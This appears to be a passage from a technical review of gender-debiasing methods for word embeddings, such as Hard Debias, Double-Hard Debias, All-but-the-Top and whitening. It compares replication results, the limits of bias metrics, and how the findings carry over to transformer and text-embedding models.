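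*[Re] Double-Hard Debias*, a student project at Princeton University by Banerjee, Ereyi and Castro, repeated the tests in English and extended them to Spanish. The English clustering accuracies were 66.5%, 74.2% and 70.4% for Double-Hard Debias and 76.0%, 80.5% and 80.3% for Hard Debias. These nearly match the first replication but don't independently confirm it, because the students used its code. The students also report the signs of the WEAT scores, which Wang and colleagues apparently left out. After Double-Hard Debias, d is −0.094 for mathematics and arts and −0.149 for science and arts, so both associations are slightly reversed.

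In Spanish, Double-Hard Debias did no better than Hard Debias on the clustering test, and every method worked much worse than in English. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that grammatical gender makes the task harder, since Spanish nouns and adjectives are masculine or feminine whether or not they refer to people. The test was also rougher than the English one, because they used a reduced set of vectors and translated the word lists partly by machine.

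### Later comparisons

Yarrabelly, Damodaran and Su (2024), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings*, trained small word2vec embeddings and tested whether k-means could separate stereotypically male occupations from stereotypically female ones, using 91 occupations rated by crowd workers. Averaged over 15 runs, accuracy was 58.0% for untreated vectors, 58.3% after Hard Debias and 57.1% after Double-Hard Debias. These differences are too small to be meaningful, since the reported variation was two to three points. Accuracy was barely above chance even for the untreated vectors, so neither method had much room to lower it.

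They found a much larger effect on SemBias. Each question in this test has four word pairs, and the task is to pick the one that best matches the relation between "he" and "she". One pair differs in gender by definition and another only by stereotype. Random guessing would pick each pair 25% of the time.

| Vectors | Chose the definitional pair | Chose the stereotyped pair |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 72.3% | 17.5% |
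| Hard Debias | 73.3% | 8.0% |
| Double-Hard Debias | 32.3% | 25.0% |

After Double-Hard Debias, the vectors did little better than guessing and yielded stereotyped pairs more often than the untreated vectors did. In the original analogy results, by contrast, scores hardly changed. One possible explanation is that the tested implementation also neutralised words that should keep their gender. Many of these words are among the closest to "he" and "she", so an implementation that neutralises the closest words needs a list of exceptions.

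WEFE's implementation has an empty list of exceptions by default, so users have to supply their own. It also departs from the published method in other ways that could affect the results:

- By default, it tests only the first four components, so it could never choose the eighth, as Wang and colleagues did for word2vec.
- It computes the gender direction from the original vectors and does not recompute it after removing a component, although a more accurate gender direction was the purpose of removing the component.
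- It subtracts the mean and the chosen component only from the words it neutralises, and leaves all other vectors as they were.

In the three-coordinate example, using the original gender direction turns "programmer" into (−0.16, 0.08, 1) and "homemaker" into (0.16, −0.08, 1). That is better than Hard Debias alone, but some gender remains, and removing the tilted direction puts back some of the frequency difference. Treating only some of the words can also change cosines for reasons unrelated to gender, for example when "doctor" has lost the mean vector and "hospital" has not.

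Zambrano and Bravo-Marquez used WEFE to compare Double-Hard Debias, Hard Debias and two other methods on GloVe vectors. They argue that published comparisons often confuse the effect of a method with the effect of its setup. Different methods use different word lists, for example. In their own initial setup, all 40 gendered words in the bias measures were also among the 44 that defined the gender direction, so the methods were not tested on any new gendered words.

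Rescaling the vectors is another confounding factor. Hard Debias normally rescales every vector to length 1 before it removes anything. When Zambrano and Bravo-Marquez rescaled the vectors and made no other change, WEAT scores stayed the same, but the score on RIPA, a measure based on dot products, fell by 85%, from 0.227 to 0.034. A method that includes this step can therefore appear to remove most of the bias measured by RIPA before it removes any gender component.

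They then gave all the methods the same word lists, used separate words for debiasing and testing, and treated vector length consistently. The methods' results became more similar. Some of the published differences between debiasing methods may therefore come from differences in experimental setups, and the advantage of Double-Hard Debias over Hard Debias needs testing under the same controls.

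## Does a lower gender score mean less gender bias?

A lower gender score does not reliably mean less gender bias. Gender scores measure different properties of word vectors, and a method can bring one score close to zero while barely changing another. After Hard Debias, for example, direct bias is zero, but a classifier can still predict from most words' vectors whether they leaned male or female before. A lower score predicts less biased behaviour in an application only in some settings. Some of the remaining gender information is also ordinary meaning, which one may not want to remove.

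### What remains after Hard Debias

Gonen and Goldberg tested Hard Debias on the Google News word2vec vectors. They also tested GN-GloVe, a 2018 version of GloVe whose training pushes most gender information into the last number of each vector, so that users can drop that number. They limited the tests to common lower-case words and left out inherently gendered ones, which gave 26,189 words for Hard Debias and 47,698 for GN-GloVe.

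Besides the clustering test, they trained a support vector machine, a classifier that can draw curved boundaries between groups, to predict which way words had originally leaned. They took the 2,500 words that had leaned most strongly in each direction, trained the classifier on 1,000 of these 5,000 words and tested it on the other 4,000. They also checked whether words that had leaned male still had mostly male-leaning neighbours.

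| Test | word2vec | After Hard Debias | GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering accuracy | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier accuracy | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Correlation between a word's original lean and its share of male-leaning neighbours | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| The same correlation for occupations | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

Which method appears to remove more gender bias depends on the test. Clustering accuracy is lower for the GN-GloVe vectors than for the Hard Debias vectors, but the classifier is more accurate on the GN-GloVe vectors.

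So much remains because removing the gender direction usually changes the similarity between two words only slightly. If the words have components *a* and *b* along that direction, removing it lowers their dot product by *a* × *b*. For vectors of length 1 with components of 0.08, the average size for occupations in the Google News vectors, the change is 0.0064. With components of 0.3, it is 0.09. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it stays close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

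Words tend to have larger components along dominant directions, so All-but-the-Top can change their similarities more.

### Clustering can miss gender information

Word vectors can still contain gender information when clustering accuracy is 50%. Suppose four words have the vectors (1, 3), (1, −3), (−1, 3) and (−1, −3), where the first number stands for gender and the second for subject matter. The words differ more in subject than in gender, so the best split for k-means is by subject, which scores 50%. A classifier that uses only the first number would still get every word's gender right. Deleting the second number raises clustering accuracy to 100%, although the gender information has not changed.

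In *MDR Cluster-Debias*, Du and Joseph found this pattern in real vectors. They computed the first principal component of the 1,000 nearest neighbours of "he" and the 1,000 nearest neighbours of "she" combined, then removed it from GloVe. Clustering accuracy was then 53%, close to chance, but a support vector machine still identified the original gender lean of 80% of the words. K-means tends to split words along their direction of greatest spread, so removing that direction lowers the clustering score in particular.

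### Why do clustering scores for Hard Debias differ so much?

Published scores for Hard Debias range from about 60% to 100%, partly because the vectors differ. *Evaluating Bias In Dutch Word Embeddings* (2020) reports results for three sets of Dutch vectors. Two stayed almost perfectly separable, while the third, fastText, was not far above chance even before treatment. For English, *Word Embeddings via Causal Inference* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2021) adds a result for GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia. Where a study tested several numbers of words, the table gives the score for 500 words of each gender.

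| Study | Vectors | Accuracy after Hard Debias |
|---|---|---|
| Gonen and Goldberg | word2vec | 92.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | word2vec | 74.3% |
| Wang and colleagues | GloVe | 62.1% |
| Aekula and colleagues | GloVe | 80.2% |
| Ding and colleagues | GloVe | 80.5% |
| *Evaluating Bias In Dutch Word Embeddings* | Dutch fastText | 60.5% (61.1% before) |
| *Evaluating Bias In Dutch Word Embeddings* | Dutch COW-small and COW-big | 100% and 99.9% (same before) |

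The training program cannot explain everything, because two studies of word2vec differ by 18 points. Three other choices could matter:

- Rescaling vectors to length 1 changes the distances that k-means uses. Gonen and Goldberg used the vectors that Bolukbasi and colleagues had released, and their method includes rescaling. Wang and colleagues considered rescaling unnecessary. Aekula and colleagues got their lowest accuracies without it, so it may account for some of the difference, but they don't report how much.
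- The studies may have tested different words. Gonen and Goldberg chose from the 50,000 most frequent words and phrases, while Wang and colleagues mention no such limit. Vectors for rare words are less reliable and may be harder to group.
- K-means can give different results from different starting points.

Gonen and Goldberg measured a clustering accuracy of 85.6% for GN-GloVe, while Wang and colleagues measured 100%. Both groups used vectors released by GN-GloVe's developers, so differences in procedure can shift the score by about 14 points even when the training program and debiasing method stay the same. Wang and colleagues got the higher score here, so their procedure does not lower every result.

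None of this explains the 62.1% for GloVe, which Aekula and colleagues could not reproduce with the original code and vectors. Ding and colleagues report nearly the same accuracy as the replication, for vectors with the same 322,636-word vocabulary, so about 80% is the more credible figure for Hard Debias on these vectors. A support vector machine reached 90.7% on the same vectors.

### Removing several gender directions

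If removing one gender direction is not enough, removing more might help. Kresin and colleagues tested this on GloVe, word2vec and fastText. They rescaled all vectors to length 1, computed the differences between paired words such as "he" and "she", and found the principal components of these differences. The first component accounted for about 48% of the variance, the first five for nearly 80%, and the first ten for more than 93%.

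They removed the components cumulatively (the first, then the first two, and so on) and also one at a time. In all three sets of vectors, removing the first component brought direct bias close to zero, and removing the others barely changed it. WEAT scores rose and fell as more components were removed, and no single component had a strong effect on them. Removing each further component also moved the vectors further from their original positions, and words kept fewer of their original nearest neighbours overall.

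Some of these results follow largely from the definitions. The first component is essentially the gender direction, so removing it must bring direct bias close to zero. The distance a vector moves cannot decrease as more components are removed, because its square is the sum of the squared components removed so far. The WEAT and neighbour results are more informative because the method doesn't guarantee them. However, Kresin and colleagues plot normalised values, which show the pattern of the changes but not their size.

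The experiment is only analogous to All-but-the-Top. Its components describe differences between gendered words, while All-but-the-Top computes its directions from the whole vocabulary. Those directions may be far from the gender direction, so there is no reason to expect the same sharp drop in direct bias.

The neighbour result doesn't directly apply to All-but-the-Top either. Deleting dominant vocabulary directions also changes a word's neighbours, but Mu and Viswanath found that it usually improves word similarity scores. For example, the vector for "Peking" would be better without "multicellular" as a neighbour. The experiment still shows that removing a direction can affect two gender scores very differently, so a test of All-but-the-Top should use more than one gender score.

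### Do the scores predict what applications do?

The practical reason to lower gender scores is that programs built on the vectors should then treat people more equally. When Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues wrote *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020), they knew of no earlier research that had confirmed this assumption.

They trained word2vec and fastText vectors and varied how biased the vectors were in two ways. They either deleted some of the stereotyped sentences, such as "She was a talented housekeeper", or some of the counter-stereotyped ones before training, or they adjusted the finished vectors with Attract-Repel, an algorithm that moves chosen pairs of words closer together or further apart. For each version, they computed WEAT scores and trained a program on the vectors. They measured the program's bias as a gap in precision (how many of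 its positive answers are right) or recall (how many of the true cases it finds).

The results depended on the task and the vectors:

- In English coreference resolution, higher WEAT scores went with larger gaps for word2vec, but not for fastText.
- In English hate speech detection, they found no overall relation. For recall, the relation was positive when they adjusted the finished vectors and negative when they changed the training text.
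- In Spanish hate speech detection, gender scores and gaps had no positive correlation in any condition.

The hate speech results also show how hard it is to attribute an application's bias to stereotypes in the text. Precision was 10 points higher for hate speech against men than for hate speech against women with unmodified fastText vectors, but 4 points lower with word2vec vectors trained on the same tweets.

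#### Matching the word lists

A weak correlation could mean that the two measures cover different stereotypes. For example, WEAT's lists compare mathematics with arts, while the coreference test is about occupations. In *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, Katô and Miyao (2024) therefore took the words for WEAT from the application tests. They created 45 sets of word vectors with different degrees of bias.

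| Application | Word list | Rank correlation between WEAT and the application gap |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference resolution | From the coreference test | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Coreference resolution | Original WEAT lists | −0.22 to 0.11 |
| Hate speech detection (gender) | From the hate speech data | −0.14 to 0.33 |

WEAT can thus predict coreference bias well when the words match. Katô and Miyao suggest that one reason it fails for hate speech may be that a tweet can contain a hateful word without being hateful. In the coreference test, by contrast, the program has to link a pronoun to an occupation, which is close to what WEAT measures.

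Katô and Miyao also used the matched words, plus their close neighbours, to make the vectors more or less biased. The two scores may be highly correlated because this changed exactly the associations they both depend on. Lowering WEAT in another way, such as by deleting a direction, may not affect the coreference program in the same way. Even at a WEAT score of zero, the program still scored about 10 points out of 100 higher on stereotypical sentences.

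In language models, how well a bias measure predicts behaviour also depends on whether the measure and the behaviour test use the same dataset. In an earlier comparison, a measure of gender information inside a model strongly predicted the model's behaviour in an application. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) repeated the comparison using different datasets for the measure and the application test, and the relation disappeared (r² = 0.025). The literature review in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) likewise concludes that an internal bias score can change while a model's behaviour stays the same.

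#### Methods that remove directions

Hard Debias reduced the coreference gap in experiments by Wang and colleagues, and Du and Joseph found a drop from 20.5 to 14.4 points. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues therefore seem too pessimistic in expecting it to lower WEAT without affecting applications. They left it out of their study because it does not break up clusters of neighbouring words.

Their other results show that clustering scores predict the coreference gap poorly. In the table, MDR is a step that re-embeds the vectors to straighten curved structure, and Cluster-Debias is the one-component removal described above.

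| Treatment of GloVe | Clustering accuracy | Classifier accuracy | Coreference gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster-Debias | 53% | 80% | 18.4 |
| MDR | 100% | 99% | 17.9 |
| MDR and Hard Debias | 91.5% | 86% | 13.6 |
| MDR and Cluster-Debias | 55.6% | 51.8% | 13.9 |

The last two rows have almost the same coreference gap, although k-means and the classifier easily recover the words' original gender lean in one and do little better than chance in the other. Cluster-Debias alone has the lowest clustering accuracy and the largest gap. Du and Joseph report only one score per treatment, so small differences between gaps may be noise, but the mismatch between coreference gap and clustering accuracy is too large to depend on those differences.

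Combining MDR and Cluster-Debias also reduced accuracy at classifying IMDb film reviews as positive or negative from 80.9% to 68.5%, even though the average score on word similarity tests rose from 56.2 to 60.2. Embeddings with a low gender score and a good similarity score can therefore still do much worse than before on another task.

A fall in WEAT or clustering accuracy after All-but-the-Top would therefore be weak evidence of less gender bias in an application. A direct test would train a coreference program several times on the original vectors and several times on the processed ones, then compare the gender gaps. The program could learn to undo part of the processing, and no score computed from the vectors alone would detect this.

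### How much clustering is ordinary meaning?

George and colleagues argue that a clustering score of 50% may not be the right goal, because some of the words group together by ordinary meaning. They consider it unclear how far apart the words should be.

The objection applies equally to the classifier. If it learns from "bra" that words about clothing usually leaned female, it can label other clothing words correctly even when no trace of the gender direction remains. The high accuracies after Hard Debias show that a word's original lean is predictable, but not whether that lean comes from prejudice or subject matter. Subject matter may account for a good deal, because k-means barely separated stereotypically male from female words when Yarrabelly and colleagues tested only occupations, though their embeddings were small.

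Predictability can still cause harm. Gonen and Goldberg describe a program that screens job applications and learns from biased past decisions to prefer men. It can do this without the word "he" if it can recognise a group of words that appear mostly in men's applications. The rejected applicant is harmed whether those words group together because of a stereotype or because of their meaning.

George and colleagues illustrate how one might separate the two with the words "engineer" and "handsome". Suppose "engineer" refers to a man twice as often as to a woman, and writers call male engineers handsome three times as often as female ones. If "engineer" referred to men and women equally often, the two words would occur together

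(½ × 3 + ½ × 1) / (⅔ × 3 + ⅓ × 1) = 6/7

as often as they do now. Correcting the imbalance weakens the link by a seventh and leaves the rest in place. Their method, BIRM, makes this kind of correction to the word counts before GloVe training.

They also replaced the clustering test with a version of WEAT that compares stereotyped words with one another. Instead of "he" and "she", it uses adjectives that people consider masculine or feminine. The table shows the median effect size over ten training runs. It also includes results for Counterfactual Data Substitution, a second method that swaps gendered words in the training text.

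| Target words | Compared with | Ordinary GloVe | Substitution | BIRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and arts | Gendered words | 0.90 | −0.73 | 0.20 |
| Mathematics and arts | Adjectives | 1.31 | 1.38 | 1.14 |
| Science and arts | Gendered words | 0.89 | −0.62 | 0.24 |
| Science and arts | Adjectives | 1.29 | 1.35 | 1.15 |
| Occupations | Adjectives | 1.14 | 1.03 | 0.81 |

Substitution reversed the associations with gendered words but did not weaken the links between mathematics or science and masculine adjectives. A researcher who ran only the usual WEAT would have missed this. The new test only partly answers the objection, since an adjective like "sentimental" might appear near "novel" simply because people describe novels that way.

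Ding and colleagues use the distinction in their debiasing method. They treat some words as carrying an acceptable influence of gender and try to remove only the influence that does not pass through those words. Someone still has to choose those words, or a rule for selecting them, and the measured bias depends on that choice.

### Binary and English word lists

George and colleagues say that treating gender as only male or female is a common but unrealistic simplification and a limitation of their work. Even a reliable score of zero would not rule out stereotypes about people who are neither male nor female, because a score based on "he" and "she" cannot detect them.

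Translating the lists creates further problems, as Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found with a Spanish version of WEAT. Some names, such as "Amy", were uncommon and sounded upper-class to Spanish speakers. Almost all the science and art nouns were grammatically feminine, including *ciencia* (science), *geometría* (geometry), *escultura* (sculpture) and *novela* (novel). Words that share a grammatical gender tend to have similar vectors, so the score partly measured grammar. The researchers replaced many of these nouns with adjectives that have masculine and feminine forms, such as *científico* and *científica*.

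The coreference test would not work in Spanish, because the endings of the occupation words would reveal the answer. Measuring the effect of All-but-the-Top on gender associations in Spanish would therefore require tests designed for Spanish.

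## Do the findings carry over to contextual and current embedding models?

The findings carry over only in part. Transformers, the neural networks behind BERT, GPT-2 and almost all current language models, also produce vectors with a large shared component and a few dominant directions, which are often much stronger than in word2vec or GloVe. But these directions do not necessarily reflect how common a word is, so the argument that removing them corrects gender scores for word frequency may not apply. Removing the mean direction or a leading component slightly improves some recent text-embedding models, but those studies did not measure gender associations. The few association tests on transformers used older models, and most of their gender scores rose after processing.

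### A few coordinates dominate cosine similarity

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector for each one. It revises these vectors in a series of layers, so a word's vector depends on the layer as well as the sentence.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured how much each coordinate (each of the 768 numbers in a vector) contributes to the cosine similarity of random tokens from Wikipedia. Coordinate i contributes

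u_i v_i / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

to the cosine of u and v, and these contributions add up to the whole cosine. Timkey and van Schijndel then dropped the strongest coordinate and checked how well the new cosines predicted the original ones. The last column gives the result as r², where 1 is a perfect prediction.

| Vectors | Average cosine | Share from the strongest coordinate | r² without that coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
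| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76% | 0.819 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88% | 0.046 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66% | 0.566 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 0.124 |
| word2vec | 0.130 | 3% | 0.998 |
| GloVe | 0.104 | 11% | 0.987 |

In BERT's eleventh layer, a single coordinate largely determines which tokens look similar, whereas no coordinate has that much influence in word2vec or GloVe. All-but-the-Top removes principal components, not coordinates, but if one coordinate varies far more than the rest, the top principal component nearly aligns with it.

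A dominant coordinate can distort cosines because its average is far from zero, because it varies a lot, or for both reasons. Suppose two words have the vectors (13, 1) and (7, 1), and the first coordinate averages 10 over all words. Their cosine is 0.998. Subtracting 10 from the first coordinate leaves (3, 1) and (−3, 1), whose cosine is −0.8, although the words have the same second coordinate. Centring removes the average, but the first coordinate still dominates the cosine because the words' values differ so much from that average.

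Subtracting the mean did not bring cosines much closer to human similarity ratings in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, but it helped in most other cases. All-but-the-Top with seven components removed was also generally effective, except in the final layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2. Removing only one component worked better for RoBERTa, but no number of removed components helped significantly for GPT-2. The most reliable treatment was to subtract the mean and divide each coordinate by its standard deviation.

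Such strong dominance depends on how a model is trained. *Contrastive Visual Semantic Pretraining Magnifies the Semantics of Natural Language Representations* (Wolfe and Caliskan, 2022) compares GPT-2 with CLIP's text encoder, which has nearly the same design but is trained to match captions to images. In the top layer, the five largest coordinates account for more than 97% of a vector's length in GPT-2 but 39% in CLIP. The average cosine similarity between random words is 0.96 in GPT-2 and 0.24 in CLIP.

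### What "frequency" and "the mean" refer to

For static vectors, "frequency" means how often a word occurs in the training text. In the contextual models Timkey and van Schijndel studied, the dominant coordinates instead responded strongly to full stops and to a token's position. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, tokens at the start of a text had an average pairwise cosine similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.623 for tokens elsewhere.

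In models that predict the next token, a vector can also encode how common that next token is. GPT-2 uses its final vector for "nurse" in "the nurse of the year" to predict "of", so a frequency component in that vector may reflect how common "of" is. Removing that component would not correct the distortion that Valentini and colleagues found in static vectors, which comes from "he" being more common than "she".

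Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, found such components in the last layer of several modern models. They looked for coordinates with extreme values on at least half of 50,000 Wikipedia passages, and found between 4 and 38 per model, out of several thousand. Then they set these coordinates to zero and measured how often the model still predicted the next token correctly:

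| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 14 billion parameters | 49.9% | 32.2% |
| OLMo 2, 13 billion | 52.1% | 41.0% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 49.2% | 41.8% |
| Gemma, 9 billion | 48.4% | 48.0% |

Zeroing the same number of random coordinates never changed accuracy by more than 0.1%. When the researchers kept only the extreme coordinates, most models predicted little besides very common tokens such as "the" and "in". The extreme coordinates therefore help most of the models favour frequent tokens, which is a sensible default, but Gemma and one other of the eight models barely depended on them. Timkey and van Schijndel also found that the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity in GPT-2 and XLNet have very little effect on those models' predictions.

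Researchers usually apply All-but-the-Top to a copy of the vectors, which they then use to compare words or texts. This doesn't change the model's own predictions or any gender bias in the text it generates.

The mean is also calculated differently for contextual models. Mu and Viswanath count each word once, but an average over running text counts a word every time it occurs, like the frequency-weighted mean of Yokoi and colleagues. This average also depends on the layer and the choice of text.

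Subtracting a single mean from all contextual vectors may not be the right approach. *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space* (2021) describes grouping the vectors with k-means and subtracting each cluster's own mean. This made BERT's and RoBERTa's vectors almost isotropic, while GPT-2's became more evenly spread but remained far from isotropic.

### Removing shared components from text-embedding models

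Current search and classification systems often use text-embedding models, which produce one vector for a whole sentence or document. *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings* (Ren, Sun and Liang, 2025) computed the mean vector of such models from 100,000 English Wikipedia sentences. Nearly all the models produce vectors of length 1, so the squared length of the mean equals the average cosine between texts. For multilingual-e5-large-instruct, the mean has length 0.85, which implies an average cosine of 0.72.

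This mean is fairly stable. When Ren and colleagues recomputed it from ten languages, its cosine similarity with the English mean was 0.97. Adding an instruction to classify the text changed the mean more, giving a cosine similarity of 0.87 with the plain-text mean.

They then removed each text vector's component along the mean's direction and rescaled the result to length 1. This uses only the direction of the mean, so errors in its estimated length do not matter. On MMTEB, a large multilingual benchmark, classification clearly improved in 29 of 38 models and did not clearly worsen in any. Retrieval (finding relevant texts) improved in 22 models and worsened in four, but most of the total gain came from five models in the Snowflake family.

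Ren and colleagues point out that the 38 models are not a representative sample. After noticing that models with a longer mean vector benefited more, they added more models of that kind.

For five of the models, they also compared several treatments, including All-but-the-Top. The table shows the change in the average score in percentage points, over 333 to 462 tasks per model:

| Model | Length of mean | Mean direction removed | All-but-the-Top, D = 1 | All-but-the-Top, D = 3 | Whitening |
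|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e5-large-instruct | 0.85 | +0.62 | +0.56 | +0.58 | −5.18 |
| Snowflake-m | 0.76 | +0.69 | +0.87 | +0.78 | −0.64 |
| bge-base-v1.5 | 0.59 | +0.23 | +0.26 | +0.14 | −1.79 |
| nomic-v1 | 0.59 | +0.08 | +0.07 | −0.04 | −0.70 |
| MiniLM-L6 | 0.19 | −0.05 | −0.02 | −0.12 | −0.64 |

The gains are all below one point, but removing a random direction had almost no effect, so the gains depend on which direction one removes. All-but-the-Top with D = 1 subtracts the mean and also removes a principal component. In three of the five models, that component is nearly at right angles to the mean. Even so, All-but-the-Top scores within 0.18 points of removing the mean direction alone. Ren and colleagues suggest that the mean accounts for most of the benefit. In GloVe, by contrast, the benefit came from deleting directions.

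Ren and colleagues tested All-but-the-Top only up to D = 3, while the rule of thumb gives about 8 for a model with 768 dimensions. Part of the gain may also be unrelated to cosine similarity. When they subtracted the mean without rescaling, scores barely changed. Rescaling doesn't change cosines, so it can only affect tasks where vector length matters, such as training a classifier.

Larger gains are possible with language models that were not trained to produce text embeddings. In *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings*, Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026) checked which tokens each text vector from Qwen, Llama and Mistral models would predict. The top predictions were mostly common tokens unrelated to the text.

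To find the source, they constructed an "average token", a vector from which the model would predict each token with a probability roughly equal to its frequency in a large collection of text. They also examined the unembedding matrix, which turns the model's final vectors into scores for each token. The common tokens depended mainly on the directions in which this matrix is strongest or weakest. Their method, EmbedFilter, deletes the strongest and weakest directions and keeps the middle ones, which improved results by up to 14.1% on MTEB, another text-embedding benchmark. All-but-the-Top deletes only the strongest directions and takes them from the embeddings themselves, so it may not have the same effect.

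Neither Ren and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues report measuring gender associations, so their results are not evidence that these methods make text embeddings more or less gender-biased. A vector can represent a text's subject better and still contain the same stereotypes.

### When uneven spread is useful

Whitening spreads the vectors more evenly than the other treatments, yet it lowered the scores of all five models in the table. *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* (2024) offers a possible reason. A classifier benefits if texts with the same label form tight groups, but vectors in tight groups are not evenly spread. Tasks that rank texts by degree of similarity may benefit from a more even spread, because clusters cause sudden jumps in cosine.

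Uneven spread can even help during fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) describes a way to make a model's vectors more or less isotropic during this training, and making them less isotropic improved performance.

The information in a dominant direction also depends on the texts. In *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025), the first principal component of the vectors for German and French summaries of Swiss court cases separated the two languages. The two groups overlapped after the researchers removed the language difference with LEACE, a method that erases a chosen attribute from vectors. LEACE helped more when the attribute lay along a dominant direction. Someone who wants to remove gender from document vectors therefore cannot assume that it is in the first component, which may represent language or source instead.

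### Gender associations after removal

In *VAST*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) applied Mu and Viswanath's method to GPT-2 and then measured social associations. They placed each word in the sentence "This is WORD", took its vector from the top layer, subtracted the mean and removed eight principal components, following Mu and Viswanath's rule of thumb.

They first checked whether the processed vectors represented meaning better. For 399 words that students had rated for pleasantness, they measured how much closer each word's vector was to those of pleasant words than to those of unpleasant ones. Processing raised the correlation between this measure and the students' ratings from 0.32 to 0.76.

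Eight of ten WEAT tests then showed stronger associations in the stereotypical direction. Three of the ten concern gender, so at least one gender score rose, but Wolfe and Caliskan show the individual results only in a chart. They also report that some effect sizes, especially for names, vary with the number of components removed. This matters for the career and family test, which uses names.

The removed components apparently carried information about grammar and the next word. A classifier given only the eight removed components of the second-to-last word in a sentence predicted whether the last word was a noun with a score of 0.62 out of 1. Given the rest of the vector instead, it scored 0.59. Removing that information could reveal associations it had obscured without creating new ones.

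The improvement Wolfe and Caliskan found in GPT-2's top layer seems to conflict with Timkey and van Schijndel's result that All-but-the-Top did not help there. Timkey and van Schijndel averaged each word's vectors over 200 to 500 Wikipedia sentences, whereas Wolfe and Caliskan used one fixed sentence and a different measure of meaning. Either difference could explain the discrepancy, and it is unclear which result would hold for gender scores in ordinary sentences.

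Ono and colleagues give exact gender scores for five transformers, but they used whitening rather than All-but-the-Top. They averaged each word's final-layer vectors over up to 20 sentences. The last two models in the table are SimCSE models, which had extra training to push the vectors of different sentences apart.

| Model | Career and family | Mathematics and arts | Science and arts |
|---|---|---|---|
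| GPT-2 | 0.30 to 0.59 | −0.58 to 0.69 | −0.54 to 0.81 |
| BERT | 0.99 to 1.21 | 1.54 to 1.51 | 0.48 to 1.15 |
| RoBERTa | 1.44 to 1.17 | 0.03 to 0.68 | −0.28 to 0.50 |
| SimCSE (BERT) | 1.55 to 1.12 | 0.47 to 1.18 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| SimCSE (RoBERTa) | 1.61 to 0.99 | 0.10 to 0.52 | 0.00 to 0.70 |

Each cell gives d before and after whitening. Whitening raised d in 11 of the 15 cases, whereas it lowered all six gender scores for GloVe and word2vec in the same study. Most of the increases were in the mathematics and science tests. The career and family score fell in three of the five models.

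There are good reasons to trust GPT-2's scores after whitening more than its original ones. Before whitening, its vectors pointed in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine of 0.997. Whitening raised the correlation with human ratings on WordSim-353 from 0.263 to 0.620. The original vectors also associated pleasantness more strongly with weapons than with musical instruments (d = −0.87). After whitening, the association reversed (d = 1.05), which agrees with what people report. A low gender score from the untreated vectors was therefore not evidence that GPT-2 lacked gender associations.

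These changes in d must come from directions along which words differ, including weak ones that whitening amplifies. The shared component alone cannot explain them, because d stays the same if all associations shrink equally.

The evidence for a correction is weaker in the SimCSE models, where whitening did not significantly improve word similarity scores and slightly lowered sentence similarity scores. Only three of the 15 gender associations became statistically significant after whitening. None of GPT-2's associations were significant before or after whitening, so its apparent reversals on mathematics and science could be due to chance in lists of 16 target words.

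Karve and colleagues found almost no change in ELMo's and BERT's gender scores after removing one component, but they computed that component from gendered words. All of these association tests use models released by 2021, not the newer text-embedding models in which Ren and colleagues measured the effect of removing the mean.
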